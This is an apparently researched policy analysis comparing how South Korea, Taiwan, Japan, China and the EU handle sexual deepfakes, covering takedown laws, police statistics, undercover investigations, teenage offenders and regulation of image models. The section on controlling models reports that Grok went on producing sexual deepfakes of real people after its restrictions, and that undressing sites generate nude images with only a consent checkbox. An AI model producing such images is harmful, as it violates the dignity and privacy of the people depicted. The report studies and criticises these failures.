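In China, the victim's main tool is Article 1195 of the Civil Code. She can send a platform a notice with her real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement, and the platform must promptly forward it to the poster and take necessary measures, such as deletion. A platform that fails to do so shares liability for the additional harm. The poster can respond with a statement denying the infringement, and the platform must then restore the material unless she complains to the authorities or sues within a reasonable time.

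Chinese platforms also have a public duty to stop the spread of illegal information, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities, even if no one has sent them a notice. Rules on online abuse, in force since August 2024, also require platforms to help users under attack shield their accounts and preserve evidence quickly. Platforms are therefore likely to delete an explicit image fast, if only because it is obscene. Neither the regulator nor the large platforms publish how many victims ask for removal or how long they wait, so there are no Chinese figures to compare with the Korean and Taiwanese ones.

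| Place | Who can start the process | Time limit | If the platform ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Victim, support centre or anyone who reports | "Without delay" | Fine of up to 3% of related sales if deliberate; blocking |
| Taiwan | Victim or another complainant, through the centre | 72 hours from the order | Repeated fines of up to NT$600,000; blocking |
| Japan | The person whose rights are infringed | Seven days for an answer | Order, then a fine of up to 100 million yen |
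| China | The person whose rights are infringed, or the regulator | "Promptly" | Shared civil liability; penalties from the regulator |

### Foreign hosts and returning copies

All these rules work best on a company that wants to keep doing business in the country. Big foreign platforms respond to pressure. In September 2024, at the height of the school scandal, Telegram apologised to the South Korean commission, deleted 25 videos at its request and gave it a dedicated email address. Telegram had been far less forthcoming when the police wanted users' data. But the commission can only ask a platform to delete material it knows about, and the military woman who praised the support centre said the fakes of her had been on encrypted apps that the centre's specialists could not reach.

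Sites set up to distribute sexual images have little reason to answer removal requests. South Korea blocks these sites, but the government's August 2026 analysis found that many were still easy to open. Removing an image from a search engine also leaves the page online for anyone who has the address.

Copies are the other difficulty. Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, told 김민아 and 안희정 that individuals cannot find and report everything once an image spreads, and that taking down the first post does nothing about the others. The centre's caseload supports this. It handled 1,616 cases of faked or altered images in 2025, up from 1,384 in 2024, and 871 of them involved people it was already helping. (The figure for 2024 is lower than the 1,807 victims counted nationally, perhaps because it leaves out the regional centres.)

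The centre's director, Kim Mi-soon, told a Taiwanese seminar in November 2026 that South Korea uses AI to match illegal images and automatically send removal requests to large platforms. This saves staff from judging each copy. Matching works well on a video that people repost unchanged, but anyone with the original photograph can generate a new fake that matches nothing in the database. Removing deepfakes therefore has to be combined with finding the people who make them.

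Taiwan's Modern Women's Foundation, which hosted the seminar, wants a similar system there, built on a national evidence database. According to 潘韜宇 (2026), *借鏡韓國防治經驗 現代婦女基金會倡建全國性證據資料庫*, the foundation complains that victims have to tell the same story to one agency after another, even after the image is gone. It asks the agencies to share updates on each case, and governments to exchange lists of illegal domains. A shared database would spare victims some of this repetition, but it would also put many intimate images, or at least information about them, in one place.

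### The Google inquiry

Victims who ask for removal have to prove who they are and what happened to them. In 2026, some learned that Google had passed removal requests on to an overseas research project, which published them on its website. According to *Korea demands years of Google records over sex-crime victim data exposure* (Jung, 2026), the published details included victims' names, workplaces and contact information. Korean campaign groups said that the project had posted the requests word for word, with the addresses of the pages that victims wanted removed, so a reader could both identify a victim and find the images. The groups said that requests from government bodies were also published.

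세계일보 reported that the gender equality ministry found the material on 25 August only because a journalist had asked about it. The ministry asked Google and the website to delete and block the records, but the site did not finish blocking the Korean ones until 7 September. About 20 contained details that could identify someone. Officials warned that this did not mean 20 victims, because some links were duplicates.

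Google apologised on 9 September and promised in writing not to share material from future Korean removal requests. The minister, Won Min-kyung, said the matter could not be dismissed as "a simple system error" and demanded that the company disclose any similar cases since 2018. Her ministry considered a criminal complaint. The Personal Information Protection Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google had a legal basis for giving the data to a third party, whether it had obtained the consent required for sensitive information, and whether it had been sharing such requests regularly or by mistake (전자신문). Regulators also began to look at other platforms.

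In October, legislators at the National Assembly's annual audit criticised Google for the disclosure and for its complicated removal procedure, 이데일리 reported. The two problems are connected, because the more information women have to provide, the more can leak, and those who have read about the case may decide not to fill in the form. A platform needs to know which image to remove and how to reach the person who asked, but it rarely needs to know where she works.

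### Speed and mistakes

The main argument for fast removal is that a platform can restore a lawful picture it wrongly hid for three days, but if it leaves a fake nude up that long, people will have saved it, and no later decision can undo that. Sexual images are also easier to judge than most disputed posts. A platform that receives a defamation complaint has to consider whether the claim is true, whereas the woman in a sexual image knows better than anyone whether she agreed to it. Japan's seven days suit the defamation complaints that the law was largely meant to handle, but they are far too long for a picture going round a school.

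Takedown rules can also lead platforms to remove images wrongly, though this risk is smaller for sexual images than for political speech. Someone could report images of a performer who did consent, or a public figure could call a genuine recording a fake. Taiwan's law can punish a platform for leaving an image up but not for removing one wrongly, so a careful company will delete when in doubt. South Korea's definition makes wrongful removal more likely, because a picture that "may arouse sexual desire or shame" need not show any nudity.

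Blocking by officials raises a bigger concern about free expression because they can use the same powers against other content. In February 2024, the South Korean commission had an edited video mocking President Yoon blocked on the grounds that it was likely to cause social disorder. In 2011, Frank La Rue, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, had recommended that South Korea transfer the commission's functions to an independent body. Taiwan's enforcement rules contain better safeguards than South Korea's history would lead one to expect. An order to restrict access must state when it begins and ends, and the company can challenge it before an administrative appeal body and then in court.

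Deciding separately whether to hide an image and whether to delete it would reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy. A platform could hide a reported sexual image within hours, then take several days to hear any objection from the poster and decide whether to delete it. South Korean rules already allow something close to this, since a company that can't tell whether an image is illegal can block it temporarily and ask the commission to decide. Lee's proposal to shorten the time between report and removal would be safer if the shorter deadline applied to hiding the image rather than to the final decision.

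Publishing removal requests is one of the few ways to let outsiders check whether companies remove too much. The published requests don't need to include anyone's name or the address of an image that is still online. Japan's act requires the large platforms to publish yearly figures on their removals, which lets researchers compare companies without exposing the people who asked.

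## What the enforcement records show

Removal figures count pictures and web addresses, and contain little information about the people responsible. South Korea's police publish the fullest figures on offenders. They recorded 1,168 false video offences between 17 November 2025 and 31 October 2026, about a quarter fewer than in the previous year's campaign (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*). This was the first fall since the school scandals of 2024. In Japan, police cases involving children doubled over much the same period. But the two countries' police count different things, and the South Korean police publish several conflicting counts.

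Each stage of a case has its own statistics. After a victim makes a report, the police record one or more offences, and they treat an offence as solved once they have identified a suspect. They then send him to prosecutors or, if he is very young, to a juvenile court. Most suspects identified by South Korean police stay at home while the case continues, although English-language newspapers usually describe them all as "arrested". In the 2026 campaign, police identified 3,430 suspects in digital sex crimes of all kinds and detained 148 of them.

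### South Korea's totals

The table's figures for 2021 to 2024 come from police crime statistics that 백 and 박 collected. The last two rows come from year-long crackdowns on digital sex crimes.

| Period | What the number counts | Number | Teenagers among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Offences in the crime statistics | 259 | – |
| 2022 | Offences in the crime statistics | 170 | – |
| 2023 | Offences in the crime statistics | 168 | – |
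| 2024 | Offences in the crime statistics | 550 | 79% |
| January to 25 October 2024 | Reports to the police | 964 | 81% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Offences recorded in the crackdown | 1,553 | 62% |
| 17 November 2025 to October 2026 | Offences recorded in the crackdown | 1,168 | 59% |

백 and 박 treat the 964 reports as the total for 2024 and calculate a rise of 436% over 2023. However, The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024) gave the same number on 30 October that year, for reports up to the previous Friday, so the full-year total must be higher.

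The size of the increase since 2022 also depends on the source. Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, gives 548 offences for 2024, almost the same as 백 and 박, but only 52 for 2022, compared with their 170. Deepfake crime therefore grew tenfold in two years by Yoon's figures and roughly tripled by theirs. All the sources show a low starting point. In a four-month crackdown in 2022, false videos accounted for 30 of the 786 digital sex crimes that police solved (한국법률일보, 2022).

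The 1,553 offences of the 2025 campaign made up 35.2% of the 4,413 digital sex crimes that police recorded. Some English reports wrongly imply that the percentage refers to the 3,411 crimes police solved. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) explains that a wider total of 1,827 also includes sexual exploitation material of minors that offenders edited or synthesised. Police solved 1,462 of these 1,827 offences, or 80%, and identified 1,438 suspects. Moon's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) describes the category as broader still, including deception and blackmail. In one example, teenagers told girls that fake videos of them were already circulating, then used the lie to make them produce real ones.

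Press reports also give inconsistent figures for teenage suspects. Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, reports that 1,761 of the campaign's 3,557 suspects, "or 47.6 percent", were in their teens, but 1,761 is 49.5% of 3,557. The percentage is probably right, because the police's shares for all age groups, printed in Financial News, add up to 100%. The headcount would be 47.6% of about 3,700, so the police may have counted some people twice, for example a boy suspected of both a false video offence and an offence against a minor. For deepfakes alone, the Korea Herald gives 895 teenagers, or 61.8%, but 895 is 62.2% of 1,438. These errors don't affect the conclusion that teenagers are about half of all suspects in digital sex crimes and more than half in deepfake cases.

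### More crime, more reporting or a wider offence

Police can record more offences because people commit more, victims report more, or legislators widen the legal definition. All three probably happened in South Korea in 2024, two of them within two months of each other.

Reports of sexual deepfakes rose sharply after South Korean police began a crackdown on 28 August 2024, at the height of the school scandal. Police had received 445 reports between 1 January and 27 August, fewer than two a day, and they received another 367 in the next four weeks, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* gives the new rate as 12.66 a day, a sevenfold increase. Offenders can't have become seven times as active overnight, so most of the new reports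 must have come from people who had only just discovered an image or decided to go to the police. The daily average peaked at 17.57 and had fallen to 2.86 by late October.

A few weeks of publicity produced almost as many reports as the previous eight months, so the earlier figures, including the 168 offences recorded in 2023, greatly understate how many people were making deepfakes at the time.

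The offence widened on 16 October 2024 to cover people who buy or view sexual deepfakes, or make them for private use. In a case from the latest campaign, police caught a man in his 20s who had advertised on social media, from 2023 to February 2026, that he would turn photographs of people's acquaintances into sexual videos. They also caught 112 customers, all men, who had sent him photographs and bought the results. Before the reform, the case might have added one suspect to the totals instead of 113.

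At the late-October rate of 2.86 reports a day, South Korean police would have received about 1,040 reports over the following year. They recorded 1,553 offences. Some of the 500 or so extra offences probably involve viewers and buyers whom police found on their own, because a victim usually can't know who has watched a video of her. This comparison is rough, since one report may lead police to record several offences and the number of people making images may also have changed.

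The wider offence probably raised the share of solved cases too. When police find a fake nude on a suspect's phone, they record and solve the offence on the same day, but when a stranger posts one, they have to find out who did it. Better detective work may therefore explain only part of the rise in the share of recorded digital sex crimes that police solved, from 69.5% to 77.3% in the first year after the reform. The share fell to about 74% in the second year.

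The 2025 and 2026 campaigns are much fairer to compare, because the wider offence applied throughout both. After adjusting for the later campaign being 16 days shorter, the number of false video offences per day fell by about 21%. 김 also reports 1,176 offences from January to October 2026, against 1,603 in the same months of 2025, a fall of more than a quarter. Police must have compiled these numbers differently from the campaign totals, since ten months can't contain more offences than the eleven and a half months that include them. Both sets of figures still fall by a similar proportion.

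### From suspect to sentence

Few deepfake suspects in South Korea are detained before trial. In 2024 police had detained 23 of 506 by late October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*, and in the 2025 campaign they detained 72 of 1,438, about 5% in both cases. Police detained a larger share of illegal site operators in the latest campaign, 16 of the 38 they identified, and froze about 3.35 billion won (some US$2.4 million) in proceeds. South Korean courts order detention mainly to stop suspects from fleeing or destroying evidence, so these rates don't predict how severe sentences will be.

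Police figures don't show what happens after a case goes to the prosecutors, who can close it without a trial even if they have enough evidence, by suspending the indictment. The Seoul police officer arrested after the undercover operation in Busan had received a suspended indictment for a similar offence before he joined the police, 이데일리 reported, and he allegedly continued offending after he joined.

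South Korean campaigners complain that judges are too lenient, and New Lines Magazine attributes light sentences partly to a belief that "boys will be boys". Sentences reported in newspapers range from six months, suspended, to ten years in prison. They are a poor basis for judging the complaint, because reporters pick cases with famous victims, huge collections of files or unusual defendants. A fair test would take adults convicted of only the false video offence, compare the shares given prison and suspended sentences, and separate those who sold images from those who only kept them.

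### Police under false identities

South Korean police were asking for the power to work undercover in adult cases as early as 2022, The Asia Business Daily's *Police Launch Major Crackdown on Cyber Sexual Violence Crimes* reported. At the time, they could work undercover only on digital sex crimes against minors, so an officer who entered a chat room full of fakes had to show that some of the victims were children. The National Assembly extended the power to adult cases in November 2024, with 272 of the 273 legislators present in favour, and the change took effect in June 2025.

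South Korean law distinguishes police operations under a false identity from those in which officers only conceal that they are police. Using a false identity requires a prosecutor's request and court approval, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults*. In cases involving minors, a 2024 amendment lets police who only conceal their status seek approval afterwards.

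Police carried out 879 undercover investigations in the 2026 campaign, more than three times as many as the year before. The investigations led to 877 suspects, about a quarter of everyone police identified, and 32 detentions. The operations took time to produce results. *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다* (장, 2026) reported 377 investigations and 181 suspects in the first six months, so the remaining five and a half months accounted for roughly 500 investigations and 700 suspects. All these totals cover digital sex crimes in general.

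Undercover work suits deepfake cases because members of a closed chat room have no reason to report one another, and the women in the pictures may not know the images exist. But an officer posing as a customer may prompt someone to make an image he would not otherwise have made. South Korean courts reject prosecutions in which the police created the intention to commit a crime, but judges need an accurate record of what the officer wrote to apply that rule.

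### Requests to foreign companies

An undercover officer usually sees a username and needs the company that runs the service to identify the user. South Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got responses to about 15,466, or 58%, according to figures Jung reports from an August 2026 forum held by Amnesty International Korea. The share that helped an investigation may be lower, since a company can respond by refusing or by saying it has no data.

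Telegram, the company that mattered most, began cooperating with South Korean police in October 2024 without a new treaty. In January 2025, police caught the ringleader of a blackmail network that called itself a vigilante group. The Asia Business Daily links the arrest to Telegram's cooperation.

Cho Seung-no, a cybercrime team leader in the Seoul police, told the forum that South Korea should join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, which has been in force since 2004. By November 2025, 81 countries had ratified it, including Japan and the United States. The Council invited South Korea to join in 2023, but the country had not done so by August 2026. Members must give their investigators effective ways to secure electronic evidence and must help one another obtain it. A United Nations convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, similarly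 requires members to be able to order the quick preservation of traffic data, message content and subscriber information.

Joining the treaty would help most when a service still has the evidence but may soon delete it, because a formal request between governments can take months. It would help much less against a company in a country outside the treaty. Cho also wants "Korean desks", liaison offices in the countries where the large platforms are based, which might help more with routine requests.

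Police have a better channel for cases involving child sexual abuse material than for other cases. American companies must report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, which passes reports to police abroad. Between March and October 2026, South Korean police opened 165 investigations using leads from this centre and other foreign bodies, and identified 70 suspects. No such reporting duty covers fakes of adult women, so police have to begin with the victim, a chat room or a seized phone.

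### Japan's count of child victims

Japanese police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes targeting children in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 in the same period of 2025 and 114 in all of 2025, according to National Police Agency figures reported by Jiji Press. The victims were 79 junior high school pupils, 38 high school pupils, three elementary school pupils and three whose schooling police could not determine. In 83 cases, about two-thirds, the suspect attended the same school as the victim. Only seven cases involved someone the victim had met online.

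The rise can't come from the law covering more conduct, because no national law on these images changed in the meantime, and the Nagoya court's decision that AI images of real children can be child pornography came only in June 2026. Either children made more images or more victims went to the police. Both are plausible, since the Grok episode in January gave millions of users access to an easy tool and also led to many warnings in the news.

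The Japanese totals are much smaller than the South Korean ones, and the two can't be compared directly. Japan has more than twice as many people, yet South Korea recorded almost ten times as many offences in ten months of 2026 as Japan handled in six months. The South Korean number also includes adult victims, buyers, viewers and people whom undercover officers found. The Japanese number covers only children, so it leaves out the women in the Akita and Sapporo cases, and a deepfake of an adult that is kept private breaks no criminal law in Japan. The difference therefore reflects what each country's police look for at least as much as how common the images are.

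Police may also handle a case without anyone being charged. According to Murakami, Japanese police received at least 100 reports of fake sexual images of minors in 2024 and identified 17 as involving AI images made from school photographs or graduation albums. Few of the cases he describes reached prosecutors. In one that did, in the Tokai region, police referred a junior high school boy on suspicion of defamation after he made a fake nude of a classmate and showed it to friends.

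### Counting by charge in Taiwan and China

A count of cases under Taiwan's Article 319-4 would understate the number of deepfake prosecutions, because the article can't apply to images made and shared before February 2023, and prosecutors can use the act against the sexual exploitation of children when the victim is under 18. Totals also depend on the unit counted. The YouTuber's case involved two defendants with 119 convictions each, so it could be counted as one case, two people or 238 convictions.

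Taiwan also has a deepfake law for elections, which since 2023 has let candidates ask the police to examine a suspected fake video and then require platforms to remove it within two days. The election commission had received no requests by May 2026, according to *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026), which contrasts this with Taiwan's laws on sexual and scam deepfakes. Lin blames the narrow rules, which protect only candidates and parties to a recall vote, and only after the official notice of the election. The centre for sexual images accepted more than a thousand complaints in its first ten months, probably because anyone can go to it at any time and no police laboratory has to certify the picture first.

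According to Lin, police in 2023 could not prove that a video of a politician entering a hotel room with a woman was fake. The same difficulty could arise in criminal trials. Article 319-4 covers only false images, so a defendant could claim that the recording was genuine, though he would then risk a charge under the neighbouring article on sharing real images. In most cases the victim can say whether the recording is real.

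China's Criminal Law has no offence of making or sharing a sexual deepfake, so the total for any one charge mixes deepfakes with other crimes. The Hangzhou seller's case would be counted with ordinary pornography cases, and Zhang, who sold undressing software, would appear among people convicted of illegally using information networks. Court statistics would leave out a man whom the police detained for 15 days over a fake of a colleague, because no court tried him. The internet regulator publishes large totals of deleted posts, accounts and products.

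Chinese officials also choose which individual cases to publicise. The men whose sentences they have published, including the Hangzhou seller and Zhang, sold images or software to strangers. A case against someone who shared one picture with friends would be less useful as a warning to the industry, so the absence of such cases from the news is weak evidence that police ignore them.

### Teenage offenders and lessons in school

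South Korean police identified 411 teenage deepfake suspects in the first ten months of 2024 and 895 in the 2025 campaign, though the later figure uses the wider definition. The number of adult suspects grew faster, probably because police began to pursue buyers and viewers, so teenagers' share of suspects fell from 81% in 2024 to 59% in 2026.

Conviction figures will leave out many of these boys. Children aged 10 to 13 are exempt from criminal punishment, though a South Korean juvenile court can order measures such as counselling, supervision or a stay in an institution. In 2024, 78 of the 506 suspects were in this age group. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026) reported that in July 2026 police near Seoul sent four boys aged 14 or over to prosecutors and four younger boys to the juvenile court for making and sharing fakes of ten girls at their middle school. A few months' difference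 in age can therefore decide whether a boy faces a criminal record for the same act. Older boys can go to prison. The Incheon teenager who received up to two years was still in middle school when he made the images, according to 서울신문's *딥페이크로 교사 성착취물 제작한 10대 법정 구속* (2026).

Police and researchers disagree about whether these boys know they are doing wrong. Cho told the forum that many young suspects lack any sense of wrongdoing and see the images as entertainment to share with friends. Lee, of the Korea Women's Hot-Line, also thinks teenagers see the crime as a kind of game. 백 and 박 think young people already know that these acts are wrong. Both views could be right, because 백 and 박 rely on a survey of pupils in general, while Cho meets suspects, who have a reason to tell an officer they didn't realise how serious it was. A boy can also know that something is wrong and still expect his friends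 to laugh and nobody to report him.

The dispute affects what schools should teach. After the 2024 scandal the government planned lessons explaining that making, sharing or watching these images is a serious crime, and police officers assigned to schools still give such talks. 백 and 박 argue that the usual lesson treats every pupil as a possible victim or offender, describes the types of crime and lists precautions. They want lessons to address pupils as bystanders and teach them about the further harm done when classmates pass the picture around, blame the victim or take the offender's side.

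Some of their advice is debatable. They suggest that someone who finds a sexual image of an acquaintance should ask a specialist agency for guidance or report it, rather than contact her directly, because repeated messages from people who have seen the image add to her distress. This may spare her a painful conversation, but it also lets other people decide when she learns about a crime against her. That matters in places like Japan, where she has to make the removal request herself.

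Aha!, a Seoul organisation, runs courses for boys who have offended, intended to build empathy and an understanding of the harm they caused. It told New Lines Magazine that the courses reduce reoffending, but a proper test would compare the boys with similar offenders who did not attend. In Japan, police are examining about ten image-generating sites and apps popular with pupils, and plan to use the findings in investigations and in classes for young people.

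### Has the South Korean law deterred anyone?

South Korean police attribute the fall in cases in 2026 to heavier punishment and the government's wider response. A year earlier, they attributed part of the rise in cases to the same reform, because it criminalised more conduct. Both explanations can be true, since widening an offence adds cases immediately, while people may take longer to learn that they could go to prison.

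The fall in false video cases is more convincing because the police were searching harder. Undercover investigations more than tripled, which should have turned up more offences if nothing else had changed. Victims of digital sex crimes did not generally stop reporting, either. Police recorded 4,411 offences of all kinds, almost the same number as in the previous campaign, and covert filming cases rose from 857 to 1,115.

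But the 2025 total was unusually high, because it included the aftermath of the school scandals, when victims were still reporting old images, and the first months in which police could pursue people for files already on their phones. Some decline was likely even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Offenders may also have moved to software on their own computers, where police are less likely to find them. The content review commission received more deepfake cases a month in 2026 than in any earlier year. This could be consistent with the decline, because the commission counts posts, many of which may come from abroad, but there is no visible sign that the supply of images has shrunk.

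The number of victims who ask for help would be a better guide than either figure, though it is also imperfect. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that the national support centre helped 3,052 people aged 19 or under with digital sex crimes of every kind in 2025. The thirtyfold rise in the headline is measured from 2018, the year the centre opened, when few victims can have known about it. Now that the centre is well known, a fall in its deepfake caseload in 2026 would strongly support the police's account.

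Surveys of young people can't yet settle the question either. In the education ministry's survey, published in December 2024, 97% of pupils had heard about the school cases. When asked what would prevent more, 86% chose education and 80% chose quick and certain punishment. These answers show what pupils think might work, and the ministry ran the survey only after the scandal and the new law, so there is no earlier result to compare. 백 and 박 also cite a 2023 survey in which 41% of young people had experienced digital sex crime as victims, offenders or both, but that survey covered online abuse in general, and the figure almost certainly includes insults and bullying. An anonymous annual survey asking pupils whether they had made, received or passed on a sexual deepfake would be far more useful.

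It would also be hard to tell which part of the reform had worked. Between October 2024 and June 2025, South Korea raised the penalties, banned making or viewing sexual deepfakes even in private, and extended undercover investigations to cases with adult victims, while Telegram started to cooperate with the police. Research on crime generally finds that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If that holds here, the undercover officers and Telegram's data may have deterred more people than raising the maximum sentence from five years to seven.

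Japan's cases doubled while South Korea's fell, but Japan's lack of a ban on private making may not be the reason. South Korea's wave of school cases came in 2024, and Japan's may have come later. South Korean offences also rose sharply at first, and stopped rising only in the second year after the reform.

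## Controlling models compared with punishing users

Police figures cover only the people who get caught. The number of sexual deepfakes people make also depends on how easily they can find a tool, and the tools come from three main sources. General hosted models such as Grok serve millions of people for ordinary purposes but produce sexual deepfakes when their safeguards fail. Undressing services are built to make them. Open-weight models can make them on a home computer, where no company sees the request or the result.

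Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two undressing sites sent customers' photographs to what they labelled as an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. China's rules for AI providers cover services offered to people in China, so they don't apply to a foreign site that runs its own copy of a Chinese model.

### Measuring the supply

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites academic research on 20 undressing websites and 29 undressing apps. Many of the websites targeted women, and the apps' marketing and pricing encouraged customers to make images without consent.

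The most popular sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the European Union. Visits are a measure of interest, since one person can visit many times and leave without an image. Mantzarlis also tested ten sites, using an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it, eight began processing it without asking for payment, and six produced a nude picture for free. The sites' main safeguard was a checkbox where customers confirmed they had consent.

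*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants on public hosting sites, nearly all on a single site. Each of these variants is a general image model that somebody has adapted to depict one particular person. They were downloaded about 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. In a closer analysis of some 2,000 variants, 96% depicted women. The most popular ones showed performers, but one showed a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

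These variants can also make harmless pictures, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not generate any images to test them. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but uploaders had a reason to be discreet because the main site prohibited sexual images of real people. The count is also two years old, and the site may host fewer variants today. It changed its policies in 2025 as a new American law approached, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. Tools remain easy to find elsewhere. In July 2026 a European watchdog reported that seven of the nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, would undress a woman on request. Only 3% of a wider set had any moderation, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

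X's restrictions of January 2026 did not stop Grok from producing sexual deepfakes. Fontana and colleagues sampled two million public conversations with the chatbot between 19 February and 27 March. About 50,000 of these included an image made by Grok that they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,000 as likely sexual deepfakes, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3% of the 50,000. Such cases continued throughout the five weeks.

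The 3% can't be compared directly with the 65% that the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported for early January, because Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok complied. They have no data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about whether the share fell. The gap is so large that it probably did, but nobody has measured both periods with the same method.

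### What each lever reaches

| Lever | General hosted model | Undressing service | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider duties | Work if the company wants to stay in the market | Operators tend to ignore them | Too late once someone has the file |
| Criminal liability for suppliers | Hard to prove, since most uses are lawful | Fits well, if police can reach the operator | Covers people who sell it for undressing |
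| Pressure on app stores, payment firms and hosts | Would hurt lawful users too | Disrupts operators until they find substitutes | Can remove variants from hosting sites |
| Site blocking | Cuts off lawful users | Puts off casual visitors | No effect |
| Offences by users | Accounts provide evidence | Police need customer records | Applies, but police must find the device |

Provider duties suit a company like xAI, which controls every request and could lose its business. Since 2 December, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited supplying a system meant for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits supplying a general system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Developers may still build models that can produce nudity.

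Fines under the EU AI Act's new ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is about US$20,000. Minnesota lets victims sue the providers of undressing apps. xAI asked a court to block that law and failed (Sunil, 2026, *New Minnesota law bans AI 'nudification' apps*). Its request suggests that general AI providers also feel exposed to rules aimed at undressing services.

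Operators of those services are harder to deter. On the morning the European ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited sites in Germany and Italy. That is too early to judge the ban, but the regulation had been available to operators since July.

Undressing sites depend on companies that obey the law. Those Mantzarlis examined relied on firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the European Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how undressing apps reach users. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual deepfakes, recommends stricter rules for payment processors, model hosts and file-sharing services, but concludes that no single measure is likely to be enough.

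Payment pressure alone has a poor record. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review earlier attempts and find that operators turned to fringe advertising networks or cryptocurrency. Payment pressure also does little to stop free samples, at least in the short run, and these may be all that a schoolboy without a bank card wants.

Developers of open-weight models can best prevent misuse before release, by removing sexual pictures from the training data or training the model to refuse. Every copy then includes these safeguards. However, Hawkins and colleagues point out that users can retrain a model afterwards, so developers can't rule out misuse completely.

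According to Alexandersson (2026), in the Swedish digital rights commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, the European ban does not clearly cover publishing a general model's weights. It can apply to someone who adapts a permitted model for undressing people and offers the result to others. This is a sensible distinction because it would cover a seller like Zhang in Beijing without making the original developer liable for everything he did.

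### The case for acting on models

The best argument for controlling models is scale, because a provider can change what its product does for every user at once. Grok made an estimated three million sexualised images in eleven days. South Korea has the broadest offence in the region, and its police recorded 1,168 false video offences in almost a year. Many of the Grok images would not count as offences anywhere, but even a small fraction of them would overwhelm a system that needs a victim, a suspect and evidence for each case.

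The change has to work, though, and X's worked only partly. Three per cent of a very large number of images is still many victims, and private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the people depicted in the sample. (That share is rough, because the AI model that sorted people into categories was right only about half the time.)

Acting on the tool also spares victims from having to discover the image. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members linked to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. It found a manipulated image online for only eight of them. Another 22 appeared on pages with a link to an undressing tool beside their portrait or biography. Prosecutors can't charge anyone with making or sharing an image that doesn't exist yet, but a regulator can act against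 the site that offers to make it. Shultz and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on their own initiative and to judge success by prevention rather than by the number of images removed.

The third argument concerns teenagers, who make up most of the deepfake suspects in South Korea. A 14-year-old who never finds a working tool does not commit the crime, harm a classmate or end up in juvenile court. This argument depends on which tools pupils use, and the sites and apps that Japanese police are examining suggest that many rely on ready-made services. Blocking and app-store rules can restrict these services, but not software that users set up at home. A boy determined enough to learn to use that software would get past these measures, but some offenders are only curious and are the easiest to deter.

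### The case for acting on use

Most people use image models lawfully, which is the main reason to punish misuse rather than restrict the models. Hawkins and colleagues studied nearly 11,000 variants of one popular model family and found that 7% were for depicting identifiable people and under 4% advertised sexual content. In a newer family, 29% of the variants depicted identifiable people. A ban on the underlying models would therefore block many harmless projects. Hosting sites could instead remove variants of named people, and the researchers suggest that sites ask uploaders for evidence of consent. Sites can enforce their rules if they make the effort. The main site in the study appeared to enforce its ban on realistic depictions of minors well, since the researchers found no variant designed to produce them.

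Consent is harder to judge for a photograph that a customer uploads, but the provider can avoid the question by refusing to undress anyone. In the Grok sample, users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 conversations, so a blanket refusal would have blocked few such requests. The sample probably understates the lawful demand, since people who want sexual pictures of themselves have good reason not to ask for them in public.

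Vague rules, such as China's on political content, create a serious risk of over-blocking. The European regulation is much narrower. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and excludes cartoons, many kinds of artistic nude, and medical or clothes-fitting applications used with the person's consent.

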